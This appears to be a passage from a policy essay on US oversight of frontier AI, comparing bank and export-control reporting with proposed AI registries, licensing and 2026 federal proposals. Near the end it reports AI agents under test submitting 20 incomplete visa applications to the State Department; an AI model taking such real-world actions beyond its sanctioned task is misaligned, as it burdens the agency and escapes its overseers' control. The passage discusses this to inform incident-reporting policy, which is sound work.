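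Bank enforcement relies on a few very large penalties. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN announced three, totaling more than $1.3 billion, against TD Bank, the armored-transport company Brink's and a casino. It also received 198 new tips and referrals through its whistleblower program and has proposed rules for paying whistleblowers. A similar program would suit AI development, where hundreds of employees may know about a large training run.

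The best check for missing reports is the cloud provider's bill. If a provider lists a customer with 40,000 chips for three months and the customer has filed nothing, an official can ask why. A register of large clusters would help with companies like Google, which train on their own machines. False claims about a model's abilities are harder to catch, because an official would have to repeat the tests. A licensing agency would have the same problem, and its mistakes would matter more, since a developer could point to the license as proof that its model was safe.

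### Reports that rest on a statute

Both working systems rest on acts of Congress. Banks report under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress strengthened in 2001 and 2020, and exporters apply for licenses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Hadfield and colleagues thought in 2023 that existing laws might allow "initial progress" on a registry. They were right, since the January 2024 survey needed no new law. But a later president could stop such a program without going through Congress.

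A licensing statute would not be enough without money and staff. The 90-day benchmark for export licenses has not prevented waits of a year or more. If Congress required a license for training runs, it would have to decide what happens when the agency misses its deadline. Letting the run go ahead would protect developers from agency delays, but whenever the agency was short of staff, the license would again be only a reporting requirement.

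### What people proposed in 2026

Most of the federal proposals in 2026 concerned disclosure and safety standards. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposes that Congress turn state laws such as California's into federal ones and then stop states from making their own. It also proposes strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce office that tests advanced models. A summary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) does not list licensing among the paper's three main proposals, although Altman had called for it in his Senate testimony three years earlier.

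In the same month, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would block state laws on model development for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A later bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of advanced AI under civilian leadership.

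Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington nonprofit, has gone furthest. Its May letter to the White House, *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), recommended reviewing developers instead of individual models, because a system's abilities come from a combination of models, supporting software and computing power. Reviewing developers fits a development license well. In August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) called for binding federal standards for each developer's safety framework, with independent checks. ARI compared this with the rules for banks, carmakers and drug companies.

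ARI's October proposal would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. BIS's 2024 reporting questions did not mention this. It matters more now, because a company whose AI systems do much of its research could improve its models quickly without an unusually large training run, and a count of operations would not show that improvement. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also calls for more government visibility into automated AI research, but aims to avoid creating any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

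A task force that Trump set up on 4 October, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has until 1 February 2027 to make recommendations. Clayton said that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports, after AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). Guha and colleagues point out that incident reports are hard to use without a register, because officials may not be able to tell which model a report concerns or whether two reports concern the same model.
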